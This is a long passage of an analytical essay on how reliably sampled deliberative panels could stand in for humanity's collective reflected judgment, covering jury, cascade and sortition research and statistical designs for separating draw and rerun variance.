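| 12 | 901 | 476 | 154 |
| 25 | 806 | 294 | 77 |
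| 100 | 503 | 92 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 2 |

These figures express precision relative to the spread of the final views, which discussion can change. Suppose people's starting views have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each group of 12 settles on the average of its members' starting views. Then ρ is 1 and the group counts as one person, but its shared view has a standard deviation of only 5.8 points because it averages 12 views, so the discussion has lost no precision. If each group instead adopts its first speaker's view, ρ is again 1, but the standard deviation of the group's result is 20 points. Agreement within groups reduces precision only when it makes the result vary more than a plain average of the starting views would.

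If all 1,000 people meet in one plenary session, they produce only one outcome. Nobody can estimate ρ from it, because there is no other group to compare it with, and it may be no more predictable than the outcome of a small meeting. Suppose the session opens with one statement for a proposal and one against, and each later speaker repeats the position of a randomly chosen earlier speaker. Probability theorists call this process a Pólya urn. After 1,000 more speakers, every possible number of supporters among them, from 0 to 1,000, is equally likely. The final level of support is just as unpredictable with eight billion speakers.

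### Who is in the room and how the discussion goes

Two panels may reach different verdicts because they contain different people or because their discussions went differently. To separate these causes, we can imagine rerunning the same panel's reflection with different chance details, such as speaking order or which argument comes up first. Rerun variance is the variance in a panel's verdicts across these reruns. Over many random draws of panels, the total variance of the verdicts equals the average rerun variance plus the variance between panels' average verdicts.

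Suppose 60% of humanity favours a proposal, panels have 11 members, and each panel adopts the view of its first speaker. Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, the verdict has a variance of 0.24. Only 0.022 of this comes from who is on the panel, and the other 0.218 comes from who happens to speak first. With 1,001 members, the part due to membership is close to zero, but the panel still rejects the proposal 40% of the time.

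Now suppose that each panel adopts whatever view most of its members held at the start. A given panel of 11 then reaches the same verdict every time it meets, so the rerun variance is zero, but about 25% of such panels start with a majority against the proposal and will always reject it. With 101 members, that share falls to about 2%. A larger panel therefore helps a great deal if members follow their initial majority, but hardly at all if they follow the first speaker. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and experiments with repeated or parallel groups give some idea of where.

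### Juries that meet twice

A jury that meets again usually remembers what it decided last time, which makes its consistency hard to test. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) avoided this by having people deliberate online under pseudonyms that changed between sessions, so participants discussed a similar case with the same people without knowing it. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that chance events at the start of a discussion would lead to different judgments.

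According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 online trials, and groups matched their earlier decision about 63% of the time. With two possible verdicts, juries would match at about that rate if each had a 75% chance of reaching its more likely verdict at each meeting. Since the cases were similar but not identical, some mismatches may reflect real differences between cases, so the rerun variance could be smaller than this suggests. Artificial groups, formed by combining the decisions of people who had never talked to one another, matched only about 46% of the time.

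Hu and colleagues attribute part of the juries' consistency to group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leans. Discussion turned the initial majority into a consensus. These juries resemble the panel of 11 that always follows its starting majority. That panel is perfectly consistent with itself but often disagrees with other panels from the same population. A jury that repeats its verdict therefore provides little evidence that a different jury would have reached the same one.

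In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied many mock juries deciding on punitive damages in the same cases. When jurors rated how severely a defendant deserved punishment, deliberation raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. When they set awards in dollars, deliberation raised the awards and made them even less predictable. The effect of deliberation can therefore depend on the scale on which people answer. A dollar scale has no upper limit, so a panel that had to say how much to spend on a project might be far less reliable than one that rated its importance from 0 to 10.

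The researchers attribute the rise in awards to a rhetorical asymmetry, meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. If the same asymmetry would operate in a discussion among all of humanity, its effect is part of the target verdict, and a panel that raises its award because of it is representing humanity correctly. The extra unpredictability, however, makes any single panel a worse guide to what another would decide.

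### Parallel worlds

Jury experiments compare small groups. To study influence in larger populations, Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly users of a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

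The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the participants who saw no download counts into two halves, 1,000 times. Those halves differed only because they contained different people. The influence worlds differed by more, so showing people one another's choices added variation beyond what came from chance differences in who was in each world.

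In a first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In a second, the influence worlds listed them from most to least popular, which made the popularity signal harder to miss. Success became less predictable, and the gap between hits and flops grew. People within one world seemed to agree more about which songs were good, but the favorites differed more from world to world. An observer who saw only one world would probably have taken the strong agreement as a sign of reliability.

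Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no download counts. When people could see the counts, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) found a pattern in political opinions similar to the one in song downloads. They recruited equal numbers of American Democrats and Republicans, 4,581 people over two experiments, and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. Each experiment had ten worlds. In eight of them, the text of each statement appeared in blue or red to show which party's earlier respondents were more likely to agree with it. In the other two, the colour gave no information about earlier responses.

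In the first experiment, influence widened the gap between the parties from about 10 percentage points to 29 among people who identified strongly with a party. The direction of the gap often varied between worlds, which suggests that it didn't reflect deep differences in values. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. For any given issue and pair of influence worlds, the chance that the parties had switched places was 49%.

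The first ten people to respond to an issue had a lasting effect: the gap between the parties among these ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later in the same world. Opinion in the worlds without influence predicted this later gap less well, with a correlation that the article gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Influence also linked unrelated issues. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life would be better in 100 years, and in another they tended to believe it. A panel that answers many questions might similarly produce what looks like a coherent philosophy, although the answers would have combined differently in another run.

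The second experiment turned the survey into a game with a $100 prize. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree. Macy and colleagues expected these changes to strengthen influence, but they weakened it. About 38% of predictions went against the trend among earlier respondents, probably because looking for an explanation made people pay attention to what the statement said. Opinion in the worlds without influence now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten respondents did (0.42). Having to think briefly about an issue made the result depend less on chance, although outcomes still differed between worlds.

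The researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar issues, and they accept that religious or ideological commitments shape people's views on abortion. Their choice of issues limits what the experiments show about existing disputes, but an idealized panel would also face many unfamiliar questions, such as what to do with other galaxies, on which hardly anyone has a settled opinion.

A simple model shows why influence reverses some results and not others. Suppose 55% of people would support a proposal if asked alone. They answer in turn, and each sees only which side is ahead. Support is 70% among people who see yes ahead and 40% among those who see no ahead. In about 68% of runs, yes takes a lasting lead and support settles at 70%. In the rest, no does, and support settles at 40%. But if 70% would support the proposal when asked alone and influence is equally strong, support is 85% when yes is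 ahead and 55% when no is ahead. Any lead for no then eventually disappears, because most people still support the proposal when they see no ahead, and yes always wins in the end.

### Deliberative polls and planning cells

The participants in these parallel worlds did not talk to one another. Deliberative polls, a type of minipublic, come closer to a reflection procedure. Their organisers randomly assign participants to moderated discussion groups and give everyone balanced briefing materials. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 such polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. They counted each group once for every issue it discussed, which gave 2,601 cases.

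Some researchers ask whether discussion moves people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe those attitudes, so the researchers look for signs of social pressure. If people mostly seek approval and avoid disagreement, groups should become more uniform, move towards the nearer extreme, and drift towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. If people mostly weigh arguments, there is no particular reason to expect these shifts more often than their opposites.

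On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of opinions within a group fell by an average of 1.3 points, less than it would if two people in a group of 20 each moved 10 points towards the middle. Groups became more uniform in about 60% of cases. They moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45%, and on average they shifted 2.2 points towards the centre. They did not drift noticeably towards the views of advantaged members. Individuals did change their opinions, by an average of about 20 points on an issue.

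This is reassuring about social pressure, but it does not show how far apart different groups end up. Each group's members could stay as spread out as before while the group averages move in different directions. Group averages also differ by chance, even before anyone speaks. The groups had about 15 members each, so if individual views have a standard deviation of 25 points, the group averages have a standard deviation of about 6 points. More generally, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) argues that polarization and shifts in average opinion reveal only part of what deliberation might achieve.

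Luskin and colleagues suggest several reasons why deliberative polls show so little conformity when other formats show more. The organisers don't ask for a consensus or a joint decision, and they discourage participants from announcing which policy they prefer. A show of hands would let everyone see which side is ahead, much as the coloured text did in the experiments by Macy and colleagues. Random assignment also ensures that most groups hear arguments from several sides. Little systematic evidence exists on any one of these features, so it remains unclear which of them keeps conformity low.

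Gronlund, Herne and Setala studied the rules of discussion more directly in an experiment. They surveyed people's opinions on immigration, then formed some groups with mixed views and others in which everyone leaned the same way. Under rules designed for deliberation, people opposed to immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to one another, although like-minded groups are the ones most expected to polarize.

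If balanced materials and moderation reliably have such effects, they make separate groups more alike, so fewer groups are needed. The materials and moderation also become part of the procedure that defines the target. A panel with moderators would be a poor guide to what humanity would conclude without them, so someone has to decide which kind of discussion counts.

German planning cells provide the longest experience with parallel groups on one question. Peter Dienel devised the method in 1972. Participedia's *Planning Cells* (2010) describes how 25 randomly selected citizens hear from experts and interest groups, discuss the problem in groups of five, and then evaluate the proposals together. Dienel's son Hans-Liudger told the podcast Facilitating Public Deliberation (2020) that the small groups work without a facilitator, which is meant to protect the process from bad facilitators. The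 organisers standardised the process so that people would accept it more readily. Standardisation also means that every cell follows nearly the same procedure, which a test of variation between groups requires.

In 1982 the West German research ministry began a study in which 24 cells in seven communities compared four energy policies. Overall, the cells favoured the policy based on saving energy and using it efficiently. The 600 participants met in separate rooms and still reached a clear preference, which suggests that discussion did not push the cells in random directions, but the published account does not report how many cells dissented. Another 22 cells considered the future of the telephone for the postal ministry. Their joint report merged their views into a list of 66 recommendations, which does not show any disagreement between cells.

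Even if all 24 cells had agreed with one another, the result would have been weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. By the earlier reasoning about unanimous panels, it would have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than 12% of all possible cells would have chosen differently. If 600 people had reflected alone and all agreed, the corresponding limit would have been 0.5% of individuals.

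### When the target is a spread of verdicts

Chance events could also determine the verdict of a discussion among all of humanity. A panel's target would then be a range of possible verdicts, each with some probability, rather than a single verdict.

In the model where people see only which side is ahead, the probabilities of the two outcomes, 68% and 32%, are practically the same for a thousand people as for eight billion, because a lead that survives the first few hundred responses almost never disappears. A panel of 1,000 would disagree with a run of all humanity about 44% of the time, which is as often as two runs of all humanity would disagree with each other. By the only standard available, the panel therefore does as well as a census. Averaging over many runs gives 60% support, but no single run would settle at that level.

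Yudkowsky expected such cases. He thought that predicting how people interact was probably intractable, though no more so than predicting one person's volition. He noted that even Fred would not write the same AI in every branch of a branching universe. He therefore wanted the AI to act on what it could predict and calculate the spread of the rest. Some of humanity's possible futures may depend on decisions people have not yet made, and where the spread is significant, the AI should leave options open, "waiting for our decision". If the result is too chaotic overall, an AI early in its development should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely.

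Spread is supposed to weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% probability that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The music experiment gives this asymmetry some support. Different songs became hits in different worlds, but the worst songs did not become great successes in any of them. A panel's rejection of a very bad option may therefore be more repeatable than its choice among good ones.

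An AI needs to run a panel several times before it can apply the rule. If it ran a panel of 1,000 once and saw 70% support, it would calculate a margin of error of about 3 points, and nothing in the result would show that a rerun might give 40%. It would then act with confidence when Yudkowsky wants it to wait. Variation between panels also overstates the spread in humanity's verdict, because part of it comes from who was drawn. An AI that treated all of that variation as spread in the verdict would hold back too often. To separate the two, it has to draw new panels as well as rerun the same ones.

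When an AI waits in order to keep options open, some opportunities expire and whatever happens by default goes ahead. When real people eventually decide, their decision will also be one run of a process that chance could have tipped the other way. But the people who have to live with the outcome will have produced it themselves, which may be enough to justify the delay for someone who cares about participation. Someone who only wants the best outcome has no obvious reason to prefer a chance result from real people to one from a simulation.

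### Would idealized reasoners correct early accidents?

One could object that all this evidence comes from hurried, poorly informed people. Idealized reasoners would know that in a cascade, a hundred people who copied the first speaker provide no more evidence than the first speaker alone, and they would have time to hear every argument.

The objection is strong for questions of fact. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents who exchange reasons and have no emotions, status or hidden interests. Each reason is a number, positive if it supports a proposition and negative if it counts against it, and the truth is the sign of the total. With the reasons −2, 0.23, 0.8, −8 and 5.2, the total is −3.77 and the right answer is no. An agent who has heard all five gets this right in any order, because order does not affect a sum,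 so the rerun variance disappears when agents have unlimited time and memory.

It returns when time is short. If the discussion ends before anyone mentions the −8, the other four reasons add up to 4.23 and the group concludes yes. Berger and colleagues also compared one large discussion with a two-stage process, in which separate cells deliberate first and their representatives then continue the discussion using each cell's strongest reasons. The two-stage process often did as well or better, partly because the second stage broke up entrenched beliefs. Even very idealized agents can therefore get stuck, and extending a single large discussion was not always the best remedy.

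Experiments with people have given conflicting results on whether early accidents wear off. A 2019 reanalysis of the music data by Arnout van de Rijt found that the worlds with influence were moving towards those without it. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of their participants and found no such trend. They attribute the difference to what people could see. A download count changes a little with every choice, so people who choose for themselves gradually correct it. A colour that shows only which party is ahead does not change until the lead does, and the longer a lead has lasted, the harder it is to reverse. Their worlds had only about 230 people each, so they could not rule out convergence over a longer period.

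Gradual correction can also be very slow. Suppose each speaker in a plenary copies a random earlier speaker nine times out of ten and otherwise gives their own opinion. The expected deviation from what people think independently then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^0.1, where *n* is the number who have spoken. If chance puts support 20 points too high after ten speakers, it is still about 13 points too high on average after 1,000, and 2.6 points too high after eight billion. In this case, a discussion among all eight billion would be more accurate than a panel of 1,000. If people copied only half the time, the expected error would fall to 2 points after 1,000 speakers.

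The objection is weakest where discussion changes what people value. Yudkowsky observes that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can reduce spread or increase it. A man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer, which would end the uncertainty. But if he is unsure what kind of person to become, that uncertainty may affect hundreds or millions of later decisions. The agents in the simulation by Berger and colleagues all agree on which option each reason supports and how strongly, so the simulation can't capture this kind of change. Two panels might each follow good arguments from different starting points, become different kinds of people, and not regret it. In that case, neither has made a mistake that more thought would reveal.

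## Measuring and reducing the variation between draws

A single panel's verdict doesn't show whether another panel would have agreed. Suppose people reflect alone, 52% of humanity would say yes, and a coin toss settles ties. About 34% of panels of 100 would then be wrong, meaning they return the minority's verdict. Two panels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens about 45% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected if panels tossed coins, even though each panel is right about two times in three. With 1,000 members, 10% of panels are wrong and 18% of pairs disagree. With 10,000 members, about one panel in 32,000 is wrong.

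Spada and his co-author compare a minipublic to a clinical trial because similar groups that go through the same process should produce similar results. An AI can test this by drawing several panels, as Leike proposed for his simulated deliberations. Leike also suggested repeating the deliberations under different rules for combining views, and letting anyone write a description of themselves and run a panel as if they were on it. He did not specify how many panels to draw, or how to separate the effect of a panel's membership from that of chance during the discussion. The measuring design, the limits on dissent and the stopping rules below apply standard statistics to his idea.

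### Separating the draw from the run

To measure both sources of variation, an AI could proceed as follows:

1. Draw *k* panels separately, each with *n* members, and store every member's starting state.
2. Run the reflection *r* times on each panel. Every run begins from the stored states, so nobody remembers an earlier run, and only chance details such as speaking order change.
3. Record each verdict as a number, such as the percentage in favour.
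4. Compare the spread of verdicts within each panel with the spread between the panels' averages.

The model behind the comparison treats the verdict of panel *i* in run *j* as a sum of three parts:

*Y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *D*ᵢ + *R*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average verdict over all possible panels and runs, *D*ᵢ is the effect of panel *i*'s membership, and *R*ᵢⱼ is the effect of chance in that run. *D* and *R* average zero and are independent. The aim is to estimate the draw variance, which is the variance of *D*, and the rerun variance, which is the variance of *R*.

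Suppose four panels reflect three times each, with these percentages in favour:

| Panel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 53 | 47 | 50 |
| C | 57 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| D | 53 | 55 | 57 | 55 |

The squared distances between the verdicts and their own panel's average add up to 40. Dividing by *k*(*r* − 1), which is 8, gives *W* = 5, the estimate of the rerun variance. The squared distances between the four panel averages and the overall average of 55 add up to 50. Multiplying by *r* and dividing by *k* − 1 gives *B* = 50. Panel averages would differ a little even if every panel had the same membership, because each average covers only three runs. Subtracting *W* removes this effect, so the estimate of the draw variance is

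(*B* − *W*)/*r* = (50 − 5)/3 = 15

A single run of a single panel therefore has a variance of about 20, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and three-quarters of the variance comes from the draw. The overall average of 55 has a variance of *B*/(*kr*), or about 4.2, and a standard error of 2 points. If *B* is smaller than *W*, the estimated draw variance is negative, and the data show no effect of membership beyond chance variation between runs.

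Four panels give only a rough estimate of the variation between draws. If the effects follow a normal distribution, these figures are compatible at 95% confidence with a standard deviation between draws of anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. With *k* panels, the typical error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(*k* − 1)) times the variance, or 82% for four panels and 32% for 20. Running the same four panels more times would hardly help, because there would still be only four memberships to compare.

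For a fixed number of runs, the overall average is most precise when each run uses a new panel, but separating the two variances requires running some panels at least twice. More reruns also make sense if recording a new panel is expensive. The best number of runs per panel, *r*, is √[(cost of a new panel ÷ cost of a run) × (rerun variance ÷ draw variance)]. In the example, where the rerun variance is 5 and the draw variance is 15, if recording a panel costs 12 times as much as running it, the best *r* is √(12 × 5/15), or 2.

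Researchers can also compare the draw variance with that of an ordinary poll. If opinion is evenly split and people reflect alone, panels of 100 have a draw standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A measured standard deviation of 15 points would mean that discussion magnifies small differences in membership.

When the verdict is yes or no, disagreement rates provide the same information. Suppose two runs of the same panel disagree 20% of the time, and runs of two different panels disagree 45% of the time. The rerun variance is half the first rate, or 0.10. The total variance is half the second, or 0.225, so the draw variance is the difference, 0.125.

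### Why resampling one panel is not enough

A pollster with only one sample can estimate its standard error using a method called the bootstrap. A computer picks 1,000 people at random from a sample of 1,000, allowing repeats, and averages their answers. It does this thousands of times and measures how much the averages vary. The method works when people answer independently.

After a joint discussion, the bootstrap measures only part of the variation between draws. Suppose a panel's chance details shift every member's support by the same amount *b*. Every resample then contains the full shift, so *b* adds nothing to the differences between resampled averages. If individual views have a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 is no and 1 is yes, the bootstrap gives a panel of 1,000 a variance of 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. If *b* has a standard deviation of 0.05 across reruns, the true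 variance is 0.00025 + 0.0025 = 0.00275. The bootstrap therefore gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points when the true figure is 5.2. If the discussion ends in complete agreement, the bootstrap gives a standard error of zero.

Splitting the members into two halves afterwards also fails, because both halves took part in the same discussion. Splitting them beforehand works if the halves then reflect separately. An AI could also replace some of the members and run the reflection again, but then the change in the verdict would combine the effects of the new members and the new run.

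### One large panel or several small ones

Ten separate panels of 100 use as many people as one panel of 1,000. With the same figures, each small panel has a variance of 0.25/100 + 0.0025 = 0.005. Averaging ten of them divides this by ten, giving 0.0005, less than a fifth of the large panel's 0.00275. If 52% of humanity is in favour, there is a 35% chance that the large panel shows a majority against, and a 19% chance that the average of the ten small panels does.

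In general, if *M* people form *k* panels, the variance of the average verdict is

σ²/*M* + σ_R²/*k*

where σ is the standard deviation of individual views and σ_R is the rerun standard deviation. The first part depends only on the total number of people, while the second falls as the number of separate discussions rises.

| Panels | Members in each | Variance of the average | Standard error in points |
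|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00275 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.0015 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0005 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.0003 | 1.7 |

Adding members to the single panel could never bring its standard error below 5 points. Running the panel ten times and averaging the results would reduce the variance to 0.0005, the same as for ten small panels, but every member would have to reflect ten times.

The table assumes that rerun variance is the same for every panel size. If small panels vary more between reruns, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears once the rerun standard deviation of a panel of 100 reaches 0.158, about three times that of the large panel.

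The calculation also requires verdicts that can be averaged. If each panel reports only yes or no, the AI has to count panels, which discards the margin within each one. Suppose people reflect alone and 52% would say yes. Pooling the votes of 1,000 people gives the wrong majority 10% of the time. Dividing them into ten panels of 100 and counting the panels' verdicts gives the wrong majority 16% of the time, because a panel that splits 51–49 counts as much as one that splits 65–35. Panels should therefore report the level of support for each option as well as the winner.

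A stronger assumption is that small panels reflect as well as large ones. An argument that would occur to one person in 500 has an 86% chance of coming up in a panel of 1,000 and an 18% chance in a panel of 100. If missing such arguments shifts the verdicts of small panels by an average of *c* relative to large ones, averaging ten small panels does not remove the shift. Measured against the average verdict of large panels, the mean squared error of the ten-panel average is 0.0005 + *c*², which is lower than the single panel's error only if *c* is below about 4.7 points. An AI could estimate *c* by running several panels of each size and comparing their averages.

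Spada and his co-author see a similar possibility in the permanent minipublics of Ostbelgien, Brussels and Milan, which draw a small new group every year. Over time these groups could add up to a large sample of the population, if organisers correct systematic errors in recruitment. Each year's group also holds a new discussion, so a chance event early in one discussion need not affect the next.

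### What agreement between panels proves

If 20 separately drawn panels all return the same verdict, dissenting panels may still be fairly common. The limits given earlier for unanimous individuals also apply here, except that each panel counts as one observation, however many members it has. With 20 agreeing panels, we can therefore be 95% confident only that at most 14% of all possible panels would dissent. Lowering that limit below 1% takes 299 agreeing panels.

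With one dissenter among 20 panels, the limit rises to 22%. With one dissenter allowed, getting below 1% takes 473 panels.

Levels of support can give a tighter limit than yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 20 panels report an average of 60% in favour with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the 50% threshold lies 3.33 standard deviations below the average. If support is normally distributed across panels, a distance of 3.3 is enough with 20 observations to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of panels would fall below the threshold. Reaching the same conclusion from yes-or-no verdicts would take 299 panels, all in favour. But the normal distribution fits badly if discussions usually settle near 60% and occasionally end near 40%, and 20 panels may then contain no example of the rarer outcome.

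All these limits concern other panels of the same size that follow the same procedure, not how many people disagree. If 60% of humanity is in favour and people reflect alone, practically every panel of 1,000 has a majority in favour, even though 3.2 billion people are opposed.

### When to stop drawing panels

Running hundreds of panels is expensive, but stopping as soon as they agree risks accepting the minority's verdict. Suppose again that 52% of humanity is in favour and that each panel has 100 people who reflect alone. The first two panels agree 55% of the time, and in 22% of those cases both have reached the minority's verdict.

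Waiting for three agreeing panels in a row is only slightly safer, since it ends with the minority's verdict 17% of the time. Even if panels were equally likely to say yes and no, the rule would stop after seven panels on average and always end with three in agreement, so that agreement is not evidence of consensus. Similarly, a designer who restarts the count after every dissenting panel will eventually get 299 agreeing panels in a row at any true rate of dissent below 100%.

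The simplest safe rule is to fix the number of panels in advance and count all of them. Another is to plan a few checks and divide the permitted risk of a false finding among them. With five checks and a total risk of 5%, each check can have a 1% risk. Allowing 5% at each of five equally spaced checks would raise the total risk to about 14%.

A rule based on the lead can save many panels. The AI keeps drawing until one verdict is ahead by a fixed number of panels, *L*. If each panel has a chance *a* of reaching the majority's verdict, the chance of stopping on the wrong side is

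1/(1 + (*a*/(1 − *a*))^*L*)

For the panels of 100 above, *a* is about 0.655. Requiring a lead of eight takes 25 panels on average and gives an error of about 0.6%. A majority vote over a fixed number of panels would need about 60 to be as reliable. The required-lead method is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

The low error rate depends on the assumed value of *a*. If panels reach the majority's verdict only 55% of the time, a lead of eight is wrong about 17% of the time. The AI therefore needs some evidence of how reliable its panels are. It also needs a maximum number of panels, after which it reports that the question is undecided, because deciding on a small lead at that point would bring back the errors the rule was meant to prevent.

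### Choosing more balanced panels

Some of the variance between draws comes from avoidable imbalances, such as a simple random panel with too many people from one country or generation. Stratified selection divides the population into groups, or strata, and randomly selects people from each group to fill its proportional share of the seats.

The benefit of stratification depends on how much the strata differ in their verdicts. In a simple random panel of *n* members, the variance of the panel's support is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is support in the whole population. If stratum *i* contains a share *w*ᵢ of the population and its support is *p*ᵢ, stratification reduces this variance by Σ*w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *p*)²/*n*. With two strata of equal size, if 90% of one and 10% of the other are in favour, the variance falls by 64%, and a stratified panel of 1,000 is as precise as a simple random panel of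 about 2,800. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the variance falls by only 4%, about the same as adding 42 members to a simple random panel of 1,000.

In *No Stratification Without Representation*, Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) studied how stratification affects the representation of opinions that organisers do not know when they choose the panel. Reflected views are opinions of this kind. They proved that stratification can multiply the variance of any group's representation by at most (*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*), where *N* is the population and *n* is the panel size. For a panel of 1,000 drawn from humanity, this limits the increase in variance to about one part in eight million.

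The guarantee holds only if every stratum is large enough to expect at least one seat and fractions of seats are handled in a particular way. The method treats the population as a line ordered by stratum, cuts it into *n* equal blocks, and assigns one seat to each block. If a block lies within one stratum, that stratum gets the seat. When a block contains people from two strata, the seat goes to one of them at random, with probability equal to its share of the block. Everyone keeps the same chance of a place, and the separate blocks prevent rounding errors from accumulating in favour of one opinion.

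No method that gives everyone an equal chance of selection can improve on simple random selection for every opinion. Benadè and colleagues proved that if one such method has a lower variance than another for some group, it has a higher variance for some other group. Stratification therefore helps only if people in the same stratum tend to agree on the questions that matter.

The researchers tested this with answers from 1,714 Americans in 2014 and 1,956 in 2016, using panels of 50. When they built strata from randomly ordered characteristics such as age, religion and education, the panels were equivalent on average to simple random panels of 51.5 seats in 2014 and 54.0 in 2016. A few large gains raised the second average, and a typical gain was about one seat. One of the researchers then designed strata by hand without seeing the opinions used in the test. His strata did better than simple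 random selection on every opinion tested, by more than four seats in four cases. They worked well for opinions on reducing income inequality but much less well for opinions on spending on parks, which varied little between strata.

As strata combine more characteristics, they soon outnumber the seats on the panel. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, so a panel of 1,000 cannot include someone from each. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that the number of quotas needed to represent every combination grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Organisers usually set quotas on single characteristics instead, but a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may still have too few young women.

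Real panels also have to cope with refusals. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report that typically only 2 to 5% of people accept an invitation. Their method favours volunteers from groups that rarely volunteer, so someone who had a 2% chance of accepting is about twice as likely to be selected from the volunteers as someone who had a 4% chance. It also applies quotas, while keeping everyone's overall chance of a place nearly equal.

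De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) explain in *Maximally Random Sortition* that widely used selection programs equalize people's chances of being chosen as far as the quotas allow, but choose from only a small number of possible panels. Some people may then nearly always appear together. An AI that used such a program for repeated draws would keep drawing the same few panels, and the variation between them could be a poor guide to the variation among all panels that meet the quotas.

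De Azevedo and Gölz instead choose with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. This is equivalent to drawing people at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes, but their algorithm is fast enough for real use. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. When they left out the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, the algorithm's panels were more likely than those of the existing programs to meet the omitted quotas by chance.

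If people reflect separately, a designer can also oversample some strata and correct for this with weights. *Optimal Stratified Sampling for Probability-Based Online Panels* (Eggleston, 2025) used response rates and costs to calculate better sampling rates for a US Census Bureau survey panel. These rates improved average precision by between 1.47% and 17.25% at the same cost, depending on how much importance was given to estimates for racial and ethnic groups. Oversampling is harder to correct for in a joint discussion, because weights can adjust the final count but not the influence that the extra members had on everyone else.

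An AI would get the best strata by grouping people by their reflected views instead of their present characteristics. It could simulate a short reflection for a very large sample, sort people by the result, and draw the panel for the full reflection from those strata. Suppose the short reflection divided people into two equal groups, and after the full reflection 90% of one group and 10% of the other were in favour. A stratified panel of 360 would then be as precise as a simple random panel of 1,000. If longer thought overturned most of the early views, the strata would hardly help.

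Stratification does not reduce rerun variance. In the earlier example, the panel of 1,000 had a variance of 0.00275, of which only 0.00025 came from the draw. Strata that reduced the draw variance by 15% would lower the total by about 1.4%. Running a second panel would halve the total.

### What to do when panels disagree

The cautious response is to act only on what all the panels agree on. This applies Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere to panels instead of individual people. But as the 60–40 example shows, all the panels may approve a plan that 40% of humanity opposes, so each panel would also have to report how many members object and how strongly.

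Requiring every panel to agree also makes action less likely as panels are added. If each panel has a 5% chance of dissenting, 20 panels all agree 36% of the time and 100 panels less than 1% of the time. Requiring a fixed share, such as 90% of panels, avoids this. The required share could be lower for preventing something than for bringing it about, in line with Yudkowsky's view that an AI should listen more readily to a no than to a yes. But he also came to worry that strict rules about agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. If panels had to agree before they could correct a faulty procedure, disagreement among them would leave the fault in place.

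Averaging the panels' answers suits questions about amounts, such as how much to spend on a project. When panels choose between different futures, the AI can average the support for each option across panels and then apply the decision rule once. This uses everyone's views, but the winner may be an option that few of the panels chose. All the panels must also consider the same options, so if each panel invents its own, everyone has to consider the full list in a further round.

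A larger panel helps much only if the disagreement comes mainly from the draw. In the example with four panels, the draw variance was 15 and the rerun variance 5. With ten times as many members, the draw variance would fall to about 1.5 and the total from 20 to 6.5. If the draw variance were 5 and the rerun variance 15, the total would fall only to 15.5, and averaging several panels would be the better remedy. In either case, the AI should decide beforehand what will trigger a larger panel, because calling one only after an unwelcome verdict gives the preferred side an extra chance to win.

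The remaining option is to accept a single draw as a fair lottery. Yudkowsky discusses a related case, the random seeds that serve as starting numbers for the AI program's random choices. He jokes that the right seed might make someone ruler of Australia, but nobody knows which seed that is, so he sees little point in fighting over it. He would roll thirteen six-sided dice to set the seeds and then auction the dice on eBay. By the same reasoning, nobody has a reason to fight over the draw of a panel if nobody can predict its effects. This works only if the AI commits to the draw before anyone sees a verdict.

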